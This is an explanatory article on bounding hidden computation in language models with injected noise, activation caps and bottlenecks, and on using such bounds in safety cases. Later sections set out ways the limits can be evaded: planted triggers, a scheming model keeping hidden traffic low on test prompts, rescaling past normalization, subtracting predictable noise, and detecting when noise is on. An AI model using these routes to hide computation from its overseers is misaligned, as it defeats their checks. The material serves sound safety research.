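# Limiting hidden computation with noise, activation penalties and bottlenecks, and using the limits in safety cases

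## Hidden computation, capacity limits and safety cases

A capacity limit on hidden computation is a constraint on a neural network that mathematically bounds what the poorly understood part of the network can carry or compute. Researchers can explain some of what a trained network does, but the unexplained part could include a harmful computation. They can keep studying that part until they have explained all of it, or they can build or train the network so that the part has little capacity, whatever it contains. To limit capacity, engineers can add random noise to the internal signals, penalize large signals during training (an activation penalty), prevent large signals altogether (a hard cap), or send everything through a narrow or readable passage (a bottleneck). Researchers hope to use these limits in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated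 purpose. Much of the mathematics is decades old, but applying it to large language models is a recent proposal and mostly untested.

### Activations, weights and the residual stream

A neural network is a sequence of layers that do calculations on lists of numbers. Training sets the weights, numbers that then stay the same for every input. The layers compute another set of numbers, the activations, for each new input.

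Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand activations, for each token. Every layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after L layers the vector is

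h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L),

where h(0) encodes the token itself and a(k) and m(k) are what the attention module and the MLP of layer k wrote. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the shared channel through which the components exchange information. Whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. That makes the residual stream a natural place to meter information, and also a convenient place to hide it.

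Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which internal steps produce a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that its explanations are often incomplete, because an analyst may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same output. This matters most when somebody wants to show that a model *cannot* do something. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, so showing absence depends on internal analysis, which leaves part of the activations or weights unexplained. Hidden computation is computation that affects the output but is not captured by the explanation or by any readable intermediate step.

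### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

The size of the remainder has been measured best for sparse autoencoders, which exist because of superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as a layer of dimension n representing many more than n features. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for some concept. With more features than dimensions, the directions must overlap, and a single neuron then responds to several unrelated things.

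A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to undo the packing. It takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero coefficient. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises or forbids using many directions at once. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, some with about a million directions. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the average squared error of always guessing the mean. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the mean.

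The error in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is called "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error on about 247,000 activations from each of several models in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. A simple linear formula applied to the original activation predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. Such a formula also predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's size. Purely random error would not be this predictable. Larger autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear formula could predict stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew.

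That last finding suggests a lower limit on the unexplained fraction. A later survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B: the unexplained fraction is 0.186 + 2.708·w^(−0.317), where w is the number of directions. The formula gives about 0.31 for 16,384 directions and 0.22 for a million, and it never falls below 0.186. This limit is extrapolated from one method, and nobody has proved that a different method could not go below it.

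Recent figures are no better, and some of the older ones made sparse autoencoders look better than they were. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction holds 70–99.9% of the variance because a few activations are enormous. An autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so its error on everything else looks small relative to the total variance. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, autoencoders with 64 active features left 12–33% of that other variance unexplained. These autoencoders had modest dictionaries and were trained on five million tokens, so larger dictionaries or more training might do somewhat better. The unexplained fraction also varies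 with depth. On the task prompts of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), it ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22.

Variance is also only one possible measure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in an 18-layer model whose MLPs researchers had replaced with a more readable substitute, 39% of the weighted influence on the output ran through error terms. The survey warns against equating such a number with a share of variance, since the two have different denominators.

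### Why a small remainder is not a harmless one

The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct seems to matter little for ordinary text prediction. One public autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B explains only 75% of the variance, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page. Yet replacing the real activations with its reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss only from 2.94 to 3.05, while removing the activations altogether raises it to 12.44. The small increase from using the reconstruction doesn't prove that the unexplained quarter is noise.

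*Lurking in the Noise* argues against that temptation. It imagines a biologist with a good model of a bacterium, in which DNA makes RNA, RNA makes proteins, and proteins carry out the cell's functions. The model accounts for 90% of the variation in protein yield. None of the known proteins works above 40 °C, so the biologist sterilises the equipment at 40 °C, but the bacterium survives and kills the biologist. The missing 10% came from RNA folding, which the model left out. One strand of RNA was folded into a knot, which opened in the heat and triggered the production of protective proteins.

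Noise of this kind reflects what the biologist's model leaves out, and evolution was not limited to the effects the model covers. The essay applies the same point to neural networks that store features in superposition. When eight features are packed into three dimensions, at the corners of a twisted cube, there are 2,520 distinct ways to assign features to corners, and each makes different features interfere. An interpreter who separates the features cleanly will dismiss the interference as noise, but training will tend to produce an assignment in which the interference helps.

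The essay overreaches when it describes every part of a sufficiently smart model as optimized to kill. A commenter objected that even pathogenic bacteria are under pressure to spread and kill only as a side effect, and a reply conceded that this was fair. The argument still works with the weaker premise that training keeps whatever lowers the loss, wherever it is in the network. If a harmful computation is useful for the training objective, its absence from the explained part of the network is poor evidence that it is absent from the rest. This removes the presumption that the unexplained part is inert, but it doesn't show that the unexplained part of any actual model contains something dangerous.

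Some experimental evidence suggests that a component's size is a poor guide to its influence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Gurnee and colleagues, who split the vector for a concept into a component tied to words the model could produce and a remainder. The word-related component held a median of 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The result shows that a few percent of the variance can have most of the influence on a model's output, but it is not an example of a dangerous remainder, because the small component was the one the researchers understood. The models were proprietary, and the survey found no replication.

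A small enough remainder may well be unable to do much, but a low average error doesn't show that the remainder is small enough. If a mechanism acts on one token in a million and the autoencoder misses the entire activation there, the average unexplained fraction rises by only about a millionth. A small signal can also have a large effect. An early layer can write a number a thousand times smaller than its neighbours, and a later layer can multiply it by a thousand, with no loss of information in exact arithmetic.

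The reply therefore needs a bound showing that at most C bits pass through the remainder, on every input and for every setting of the weights that the constraint permits. Adding noise is one way to get this bound. The later layer then amplifies the noise along with the signal, so C can be calculated from the signal-to-noise ratio using information theory.

### Four things "capacity" can mean

A bound could apply to quantities other than bits per message, and arguments about hidden computation go wrong when they treat a bound on one quantity as a bound on another.

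*Bits passed between layers* can be measured by channel capacity, the largest number of bits that a noisy connection can reliably carry per use. Even without deliberate noise, numerical precision sets a rough upper limit. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per token, so at 16 bits each it can hold at most 36,864 bits per token. That is equivalent to several pages of text, so the limit is far too loose to be reassuring.

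*Bits stored in the weights* limit how much a network can know before it reads any input. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers, some of them on random data, which can only be memorized. Memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2–4 bits, based on that result and an earlier estimate of 2. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights holds around 450 megabytes. These figures measure what ordinary training achieves. Someone who sets the weights deliberately can store more, up to 16 bits in a 16-bit weight.

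*The number of operations* is the total count of additions and multiplications in a run. It limits how much work a network can do, whether the work happens in parallel or in sequence.

*The length of the longest serial chain* is the number of steps in a computation that must be done one after another. A million multiplications done in parallel count as one step, while a hundred multiplications that each need the previous result count as a hundred. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as written reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Redwood Research, 2026) proposes a different way to measure it that requires only the architecture, the training recipe and the deployment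 set-up.

Suppose the first half of a network can send the second half only one bit per input, far less than the 36,864 bits per token above, and that bit means "this request comes from the target company". When the bit flips, the second half can draw on hundreds of megabytes of stored instructions and perform billions of operations in a chain fifty layers deep, all without exceeding the limit on bits passed. The limit rules out any plan that needs two bits of detail about the request, but still allows a plan that needs only a trigger.

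### Safety cases

A safety case connects a mathematical bound of any of these kinds to a decision about a real system. Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A *claim* is a statement about the system that could turn out false, for instance that the unexplained part of a model passes at most ten bits from prompt to answer. *Evidence* supports the claim, and can be a proof, a measured noise level, or a test that the cap on activations holds. The *argument* is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats these three as the standard parts of a safety case. A *defeater* is a reason why a claim may be false or unsupported. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett,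 Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional robotics firm that uses an AI agent to write its code. One challenge to the claim that the firm could take a misbehaving agent down in time was that the agent's code might already be in shipped products. For a capacity bound, an obvious defeater is that information could take a second path around the noisy connection.

Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for AI for relying too heavily on checks made at deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the case. Capacity limits fit this older approach fairly well, since a developer has to choose them before or during training.

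### What might search for a way around a limit

Whether a defeater is far-fetched depends on what kind of process is searching for it. An adversarial optimizer is any process that searches for ways around a constraint, whether or not it has intentions.

Training itself is the mildest case. It only moves the weights in small steps toward a lower loss, but it will use any freedom that a constraint leaves open. Under an activation penalty, for example, it can easily shrink the activations and enlarge the weights that read them, which preserves the message and avoids the penalty. Delisle and Tan found a related but harmless effect in sparse autoencoders. Their rule limited how many features could fire but did not penalise how strongly they fired. On tokens with massive activations, training in three of the models used about 63 of the 64 permitted features for directions that overlapped the dominant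 one. *Lurking in the Noise* describes a worse version, in which developers train a model to reduce the harm that an interpretability tool detects and so push the harm into the part that the tool cannot detect.

A strategic model can reason about its own situation and act to get past the limit. It cannot write to its own weights directly, but it chooses its outputs, which affect what training reinforces and what evaluators measure. If evaluators estimate the traffic through the remainder from a set of test prompts, a model that recognises tests could keep the traffic low on those prompts. However, the model's reasoning runs on the constrained network, so a limit that holds on every input also applies to the computation it uses for scheming.

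The hardest opponent is a person who sets the weights directly, such as an attacker, an insider, or a red team hired to break the limit. They do not have to find a solution by small steps, can use all 16 bits of a weight where training would store about four, and can plant a response to one secret input that no test will hit. An activation penalty does not stop them, because it acts only through the training loss. Injected noise and a hard cap still apply, provided the person controls only the weights and not the code that runs them. A ceiling proved for every possible setting of the weights therefore covers this person, as well as the strategic model and the training process. A ceiling measured on one trained network may fail as soon as anyone changes its weights.

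## Compact proofs of small transformers and their unexplained remainder

A developer could leave a trained network unchanged, rather than build a limit into it, and try to prove that the unexplained part does no damage. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on transformers small enough to explain almost completely. They trained 151 models on one toy task, wrote 102 proof strategies and measured how much accuracy each strategy could guarantee. Even in these models, the small unexplained part greatly weakened the guarantees from the proofs that needed the least computation.

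### A transformer that finds the largest number

Each model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP and a residual stream of 32 numbers per token. The models differ only in their random seed, and on average they are right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The output depends on three paths through the network. The QK circuit sets how much attention the last position pays to each of the four tokens. The OV circuit converts the attended tokens into scores for the 64 possible answers. The direct path carries the last token to the output without going through the attention head. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A token gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one whose value is smaller by 1. The order of the tokens and the direct path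 have little effect on the output.

A proof in this setting guarantees that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. It consists of a general argument that a certain calculation gives a valid b for any weights, plus a run of that calculation on one model's weights. The run makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so the researchers measured length in floating-point operations (FLOPs). They also counted unexplained dimensions, the numbers someone would still have to look up to know the model's behaviour after accepting the explanation.

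### From brute force to cheaper proofs

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy without needing any explanation of how the model works, so all 2^30 output scores (64 for each of the 2^24 inputs) remain unexplained.

The cubic proof relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average over tokens. If no smaller number can pull the answer away from the maximum when it fills the spare positions by itself, then no mixture of those numbers can either. The proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the least favourable order for each. The number of cases grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about four million times fewer operations than brute force. It also scales to longer inputs. For models that pick the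 largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

The sub-cubic proofs handle tokens only in pairs, so they have to split quantities that depend on three tokens into parts and take the worst case of each part separately. They also group all numbers sufficiently far below the maximum and bound the harm from each one by the harm from the worst in the group.

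Taking the worst case of each part of a model separately can give a bound far below the true minimum. Suppose one part contributes k(y) to a score and another contributes −k(y), where k(y) ranges from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising the parts separately gives 0 for the first and −10 for the second, a total of −10, because the two minima can use different values of y. Gross and colleagues partly closed this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimum. That step alone raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702.

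| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores approximated | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Same, with the cheapest bound on the approximation error | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |
| Same, with a cheap bound on the direct path too | 2^21 | 0.283 | 2^13 |

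The accuracies are averages over the 151 models. The last four proofs take about the same total compute because each still has to multiply out the matrices of the OV circuit. The methods that need less compute save it only on the attention scores and the direct path. Gross and colleagues last revised the paper in December 2024, and summaries of the first version give higher guarantees, 0.98 for the cubic proof and 0.83 for the sub-cubic one.

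### Why a small residual is expensive to bound

The steepest drop in the table, from 0.675 to 0.316, comes from the attention scores. These form a 64-by-64 matrix, with a row for each possible last token and a column for each token it could attend to. This matrix is the product of four smaller ones. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its size. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the first singular value is just over 7,440 and the second just under 15, so the first pattern explains almost the whole matrix. In that pattern, attention rises with the size of the attended number and hardly depends on the last token.

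The proof must still bound the residual. Attention depends only on differences between scores in the same row, so the residual matters only if its entries differ widely within a row. After the researchers had removed the leading patterns from each of the four matrices, the largest such difference was just under 1.85. Raising a number by one changes its score by about 7, roughly four times as much, so the residual is harmless.

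However, finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the four matrices, which is the work that a short proof is supposed to avoid. The cheaper methods bound each matrix separately and then combine the bounds. For two matrices A and B, the main one is

max over r, i, j of [(AB)(r,i) − (AB)(r,j)] ≤ max over r of Σₖ |A(r,k)| · max over i, j of [B(k,i) − B(k,j)].

The absolute values on the right ignore cancellation between positive and negative terms. The formula also uses the worst pair of columns for each k separately, although the same pair must apply to every k. With 32 terms of equal size and random sign, the true sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times the size of a single term, but the bound allows for 32 times. Each further multiplication loosens the bound again in the same way.

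By multiplying some of the matrices together first, the researchers could prove a bound of 5.67, which is still less than one step. When they applied the formula recursively, without multiplying any matrices together, the bound rose to 97, or about 14 steps. Another method that takes little compute, multiplying the overall sizes of the four matrices, gave 2,732, about six times the whole range of the attention scores.

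Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. The four residual matrices look random, and the errors from random matrices rarely reinforce each other. But a proof has to rule out the rare case where they do, and the researchers suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why it doesn't occur. Better explanations do help, since among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was generally tighter for models whose attention table was closer to a single pattern.

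### Worst-case and random replacement

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They replace the part they consider unimportant with zeros, an average, or values from another input, and check whether the behaviour persists. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of token order on attention to zero, for example, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

A proof amounts to a harsher ablation, which the paper calls pessimal. The guarantee must hold for anything the unexplained part could contain, given what the prover has established about it, so it can't exceed the accuracy the model would have with the worst permitted values in that part. A safety case needs this standard against someone who sets the weights deliberately. The same standard explains why the guaranteed accuracy can be as low as 28% for models that are almost always right.

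The researchers also replaced the entries of the four residual matrices with random numbers from the same distribution, 100 times, and measured the largest difference within a row of the product. It averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real residual's value of 1.85 is much closer to this average than to the worst case of 97, but it is still about four standard deviations above the average, so training has given the residual some structure. Its errors are larger for larger numbers. The researchers hypothesize that a large maximum usually has a wide lead over the runner-up, so training has little reason to remove errors there.

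Even a tight guarantee of this kind would not rule out a planted trigger, because a model that misbehaves on only one of the 16.8 million inputs is still more than 99.99999% accurate. The guarantee also requires a formal definition of correct behaviour, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but much harder for "does not help the attacker".

### Proofs for other networks

Later work extended the method to networks with MLPs, with mixed results. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that earlier explanations of networks that do clock arithmetic either left the MLP as a black box or listed its behaviour on every input, which does not compress it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), researchers trained 100 one-layer networks to compose permutations of five objects. A proof based on their explanation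 guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. The researchers then found that many of the networks with a 0% guarantee deviated from the explanation. A failed proof can therefore reveal a gap in understanding that an average score might hide.

Writing a new proof by hand for each model does not scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which has Gross as a corresponding author, shows how to derive one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from a single list of features. The proof carries an error bound forward from layer to layer:

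ε(l) ≤ K(l) · ε(l−1) + t(l),

where ε(l) bounds the reconstruction error at layer l, K(l) is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and t(l) is the new error that the layer adds. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error at the start would count 1,024 times at the end. For the small story-writing models in the study, the bound on the whole model was vacuous, meaning that it guaranteed nothing. Only bounds within a single MLP layer were informative.

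Part of t(l) arises when several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers added a penalty for this to the crosscoder's training. The penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80% and increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained about 60% of the performance with a weaker penalty, compared with 10% without one. The penalty simplifies the description of the model without simplifying the model.

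### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, although it sees the compact proofs as a useful starting point. ARC instead works on heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate from the known structure of a network and treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. These estimates can be wrong. For the residual matrices above, a heuristic argument would presumably give an estimate near the random figure of 1.31. That is far closer to the truth than 97, but too low because it misses the structure that training created.

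ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets a concrete target for these estimates. The usual way to estimate a model's average output is to run it on N random inputs, which gives a squared error of about the output's variance divided by N. ARC's conjecture, which it calls the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights, that lets an algorithm do at least as well with the same computation and no sampling. The comparison averages over many related questions about the network, because an explanation could simply include the answer to a single question.

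The hope is to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes far more efficiently than by sampling. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to observe it. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results.

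ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as large and as opaque as the network, and it doesn't require the estimating algorithm to check them. ARC defends this by arguing that a second algorithm would build the explanation alongside training and could be relied on to report what training did. A safety case would need separate evidence that the second algorithm is reliable, because a false explanation could produce a reassuring estimate.

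The clearest result so far is for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how the averages, correlations and higher-order correlations of the input distribution change from layer to layer. They proved that for MLPs of fixed depth, this method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width, when the required accuracy is high enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage was greater for rarer events.

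The method works because higher-order correlations are usually small in a wide random network, so the algorithm can drop them. Weights chosen to defeat the algorithm could make those correlations the largest ones. For this reason, ARC does not expect the same method to work for two-layer networks with arbitrary second-layer weights, a case on which it reported substantial but incomplete progress. The error guarantee of Wu and colleagues is likewise an average over random weights, so it does not cover weights chosen by an adversarial optimizer.

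### When small effects can be ignored

Physicists use renormalisation to work out which fine details of a system they can ignore. They average over its small-scale parts, rescale what is left, and repeat. Some influences grow with each repetition and others shrink. Those that shrink are irrelevant to the system's large-scale behaviour, however many there are. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for neural networks. It uses "separation of scales" for the property that fine-grained fluctuations can safely be ignored at a chosen level of description.

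Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't prove a bound. It aims for guarantees "or at least diagnostics" of when the property holds. The main obstacle is that a network has no obvious equivalent of distance or energy by which to sort its parts into coarse and fine. Candidates include the size of a pattern in the activations and the length of text over which a feature stays constant. Greenspan and colleagues warn that a poor choice could make the simplified description cryptic. The attention table's singular values of 7,440 and 15 are very cleanly separated by size, but that separation still did not yield a worst-case bound that takes little compute.

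*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 Anthropic study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, indicates that the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance in language models too. Researchers took a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and computed the direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Because these all share a narrow residual stream, the parameters imply about 331 million connections, many of which are side effects of the sharing. The study calls connections "interference weights" if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. For instance, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

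The researchers measured how much each connection changes the output and, for a sample of connections, whether removing the connection makes the predictions worse. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. Many of the network's connections therefore contribute almost nothing to its predictions on ordinary text. But helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size of effect, so no size cut-off separates them. The helpful connections also still outnumbered the original model's parameters, so much remains to be explained.

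These measurements are averages over training text, so a connection that matters only after a rare trigger would also look ineffective. Pruning that connection would at least remove the threat, while ignoring it would not.

### Changing the network instead of the proof

That difference is the main reason to change the network. Training left the residuals in the models of Gross and colleagues because they barely reduced accuracy, and the prover then had to bound them. The models are just as accurate without the effect of token order on attention, for example, so a developer could delete that effect from the network instead of bounding it.

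In a language model, the unexplained part usually does some useful work, so deleting all of it would hurt performance. A developer could instead keep that part and limit how much information it can carry, for example by adding permanent noise to the activations and limiting their size. The developer would then not have to prove that the part has no structure.

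## Injected noise with a cap on activation size

A commenter on the online post about the compact proofs proposed a way to build in such a limit. Gross and colleagues had replaced the unexplained matrices with random numbers to test whether they contained structure. The commenter suggested adding random noise to every neuron, or to the residual stream between layers, during both training and use. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, or a penalty on large activations would keep the network from making its activations so large that the noise had little effect. Every mechanism that affects the output would then need a signal stronger than the noise. An analyst could treat anything weaker as structureless, because the noise would overwhelm any structure it had.

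The comment contains no bound or experiment. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of noisy channels supplies the bound, but it supports only part of the argument.

### From a noise level to a number of bits

"Information" is hard to define in an ordinary network. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) points out that the activations are exact values. In exact arithmetic, a single number could carry an unlimited string of digits. Noise removes this problem because a later layer can't reliably distinguish two values that are much closer together than the typical noise.

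At a single coordinate of the residual stream, later layers receive the sum of the explained part's contribution, the unexplained remainder's contribution r, and the noise z. In the worst case, they can subtract the explained part's contribution exactly, which leaves y = r + z. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s, independently of everything else in the network. The mean square of r is at most e·s, so the remainder's signal-to-noise ratio is at most e.

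The information that y gives about r is the entropy of y (its uncertainty, in bits) minus the entropy that is left once r is known. What is left is only the noise. Signal and noise are independent, so their variances add, and y has variance of at most s(1 + e). Of all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, and widening one from variance s to s(1 + e) adds ½ log2(1 + e) bits. For d coordinates with independent noise, the capacity C therefore satisfies

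C ≤ (d/2) log2(1 + e) bits per token per noisy crossing.

Concentrating the power in a few coordinates can't raise the information above this bound, because each doubling of a coordinate's power adds at most half a bit. Later computation can't either, because processing y cannot add information about r. The bound therefore holds for any setting of the weights, as long as the power limit holds.

Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. At that width the bound gives:

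| Remainder's power relative to noise (e) | Bits per token | Total for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 37 kilobytes |
| 1 | 2,048 | 2.6 megabytes |
| 100 | about 13,600 | 17 megabytes |

In the first row, each coordinate of the remainder is typically a tenth of the size of the noise, too small for anyone to read a message from one coordinate. But a later layer can add up all 4,096 coordinates with suitable signs. This increases the signal 4,096-fold and the noise only 64-fold (the square root of 4,096), so the signal becomes 6.4 times as large as the noise. A yes-or-no message sent this way would be misread less than once in ten billion times. The commenter's inference therefore holds only for a single coordinate. Pushing the capacity below a tenth of a bit per token would require noise with about 30,000 times the power of the remainder.

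That much noise would also damage the explained part. Suppose an explanation misses 20% of the variance, which is close to the floor that Engels and colleagues extrapolated for Gemma 2 9B. To reach e = 0.01, the noise must have 100 times the variance of the unexplained remainder, which is 20 times the total variance of the activations. The explained part could then carry at most about 116 bits per token, which is probably far too little for a capable language model. If the explanation missed only 0.1% of the variance, the noise would need only a tenth of the total variance, and the explained part could carry about 7,000 bits per token. So the scheme works only if training produces activations in which explained features are strong and everything else is weak. Training with noise favors such activations, but nobody has shown how far this effect goes in a language model.

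### What the bound leaves free

The bound covers only messages that cross a noisy point in the remainder. Even a one-bit message can trigger a large computation between two such points, and the noise doesn't reach the intermediate steps of that computation unless the developer also adds noise to the neurons inside the MLPs.

A hidden computation can also take its input from explained features. Suppose an analyst has correctly identified a direction in the residual stream that represents "this request mentions a bank". A harmful mechanism in a later layer can use that feature as its trigger without any information passing through the remainder.

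The exact strength of an explained feature can also carry a message. If a feature's strength is typically 100 times the size of the noise, it can carry about 6.6 bits. An explanation that only accounts for whether the feature is on or off covers at most one of those bits. With 64 active features, this leaves more than 350 unexplained bits per token, compared with 29 in the remainder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs these strengths, so the leftover bits count as explained variance even though nobody has explained what they mean.

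The limit also applies to each token separately. Attention gives later tokens access to information stored at earlier ones, so the total can grow by up to 29 bits with each new token. A limit of 29 bits per token would rule out a hidden plan that must pass a page of detail through one token, but not a plan whose details build up over a thousand tokens.

### An average limit and a limit on every input

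Weight decay and an activation penalty act only during training, and the penalty limits only the average size of the activations. Suppose a remainder is silent on all inputs except one in a million. It can meet an average of e = 0.01 and still have a million times the average power on the one input, which makes e = 10,000 there. The bound for that input is

(4,096/2) log2(1 + 10,000) ≈ 27,000 bits per token.

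Averaged over all inputs, that is less than 0.03 bits, so a developer who measured average traffic would see almost none. A planted trigger would produce the same pattern.

A hard cap prevents this by shrinking any vector that exceeds a fixed length, whatever the input or weights. It is harder to apply to the remainder, because the remainder is defined only relative to an explanation. A developer could run a sparse autoencoder inside the network, pass its reconstruction through unchanged, and shrink the reconstruction error whenever its squared length exceeded d·e·s. The autoencoder would then have to run at every capped layer, and the exact strengths of its features could still carry messages.

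Capping the whole activation vector is simpler, but it only bounds the explained and unexplained traffic together. With a total signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the limit is 13,600 bits per token, and the cap alone doesn't prevent the unexplained traffic from using all of them. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied make the cap less effective, because a cap loose enough to allow them barely restricts the other coordinates. Separate caps on each coordinate would avoid this problem if the model could be trained to do without its massive activations.

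### Rescaling the signal or removing the noise

Transformers usually normalize the residual stream before each attention module and MLP, rescaling the vector to a standard size. Training can therefore easily get around noise of a fixed size. If every component writes values 1,000 times larger, normalization divides both the signal and the noise by about 1,000, and later layers receive the same signal with 1,000 times less noise. This raises e from 0.01 to 10,000 and the bound from 29 bits to 27,000, without increasing the training loss unless the penalty applies to the stream before normalization.

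Adding the noise directly after normalization closes this route, because the vector has the same length there on every input, so the normalization layer acts as a hard cap on the whole vector. But the bound for one reading doesn't hold for the whole network, because the residual stream stays free of noise and every module that reads it gets a fresh draw. A model with 50 layers has 100 such modules. By combining 100 noisy readings of the same value, it can reduce the noise variance 100-fold, which raises the bound from 29 bits to 2,048.

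The derivation also requires noise that the network can't predict. Computers normally generate noise from a seed with a deterministic formula. If an engineer fixes the seed to make runs reproducible and the same noise vector recurs in every run, the network can learn during training to subtract it, and the capacity limit disappears. Someone who knows the seed and sets the weights could do the same deliberately. Drawing a new secret seed for each run and feeding it into a cryptographic generator would prevent this. Noise correlated across coordinates is also weaker than its variance suggests, because the network can send information in the directions with little noise.

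An operator may want to switch the noise off after training, because this usually improves the outputs. Developers do this with dropout, a common method that sets a random share of activations to zero during training. But a capacity bound holds only while the noise is on. A model may also be able to detect whether it is on. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They perturbed the attention and MLP outputs at every layer for the tokens of one sentence, then asked the model which of two sentences they had perturbed. When the perturbation was strong enough, every model answered correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most were always correct.

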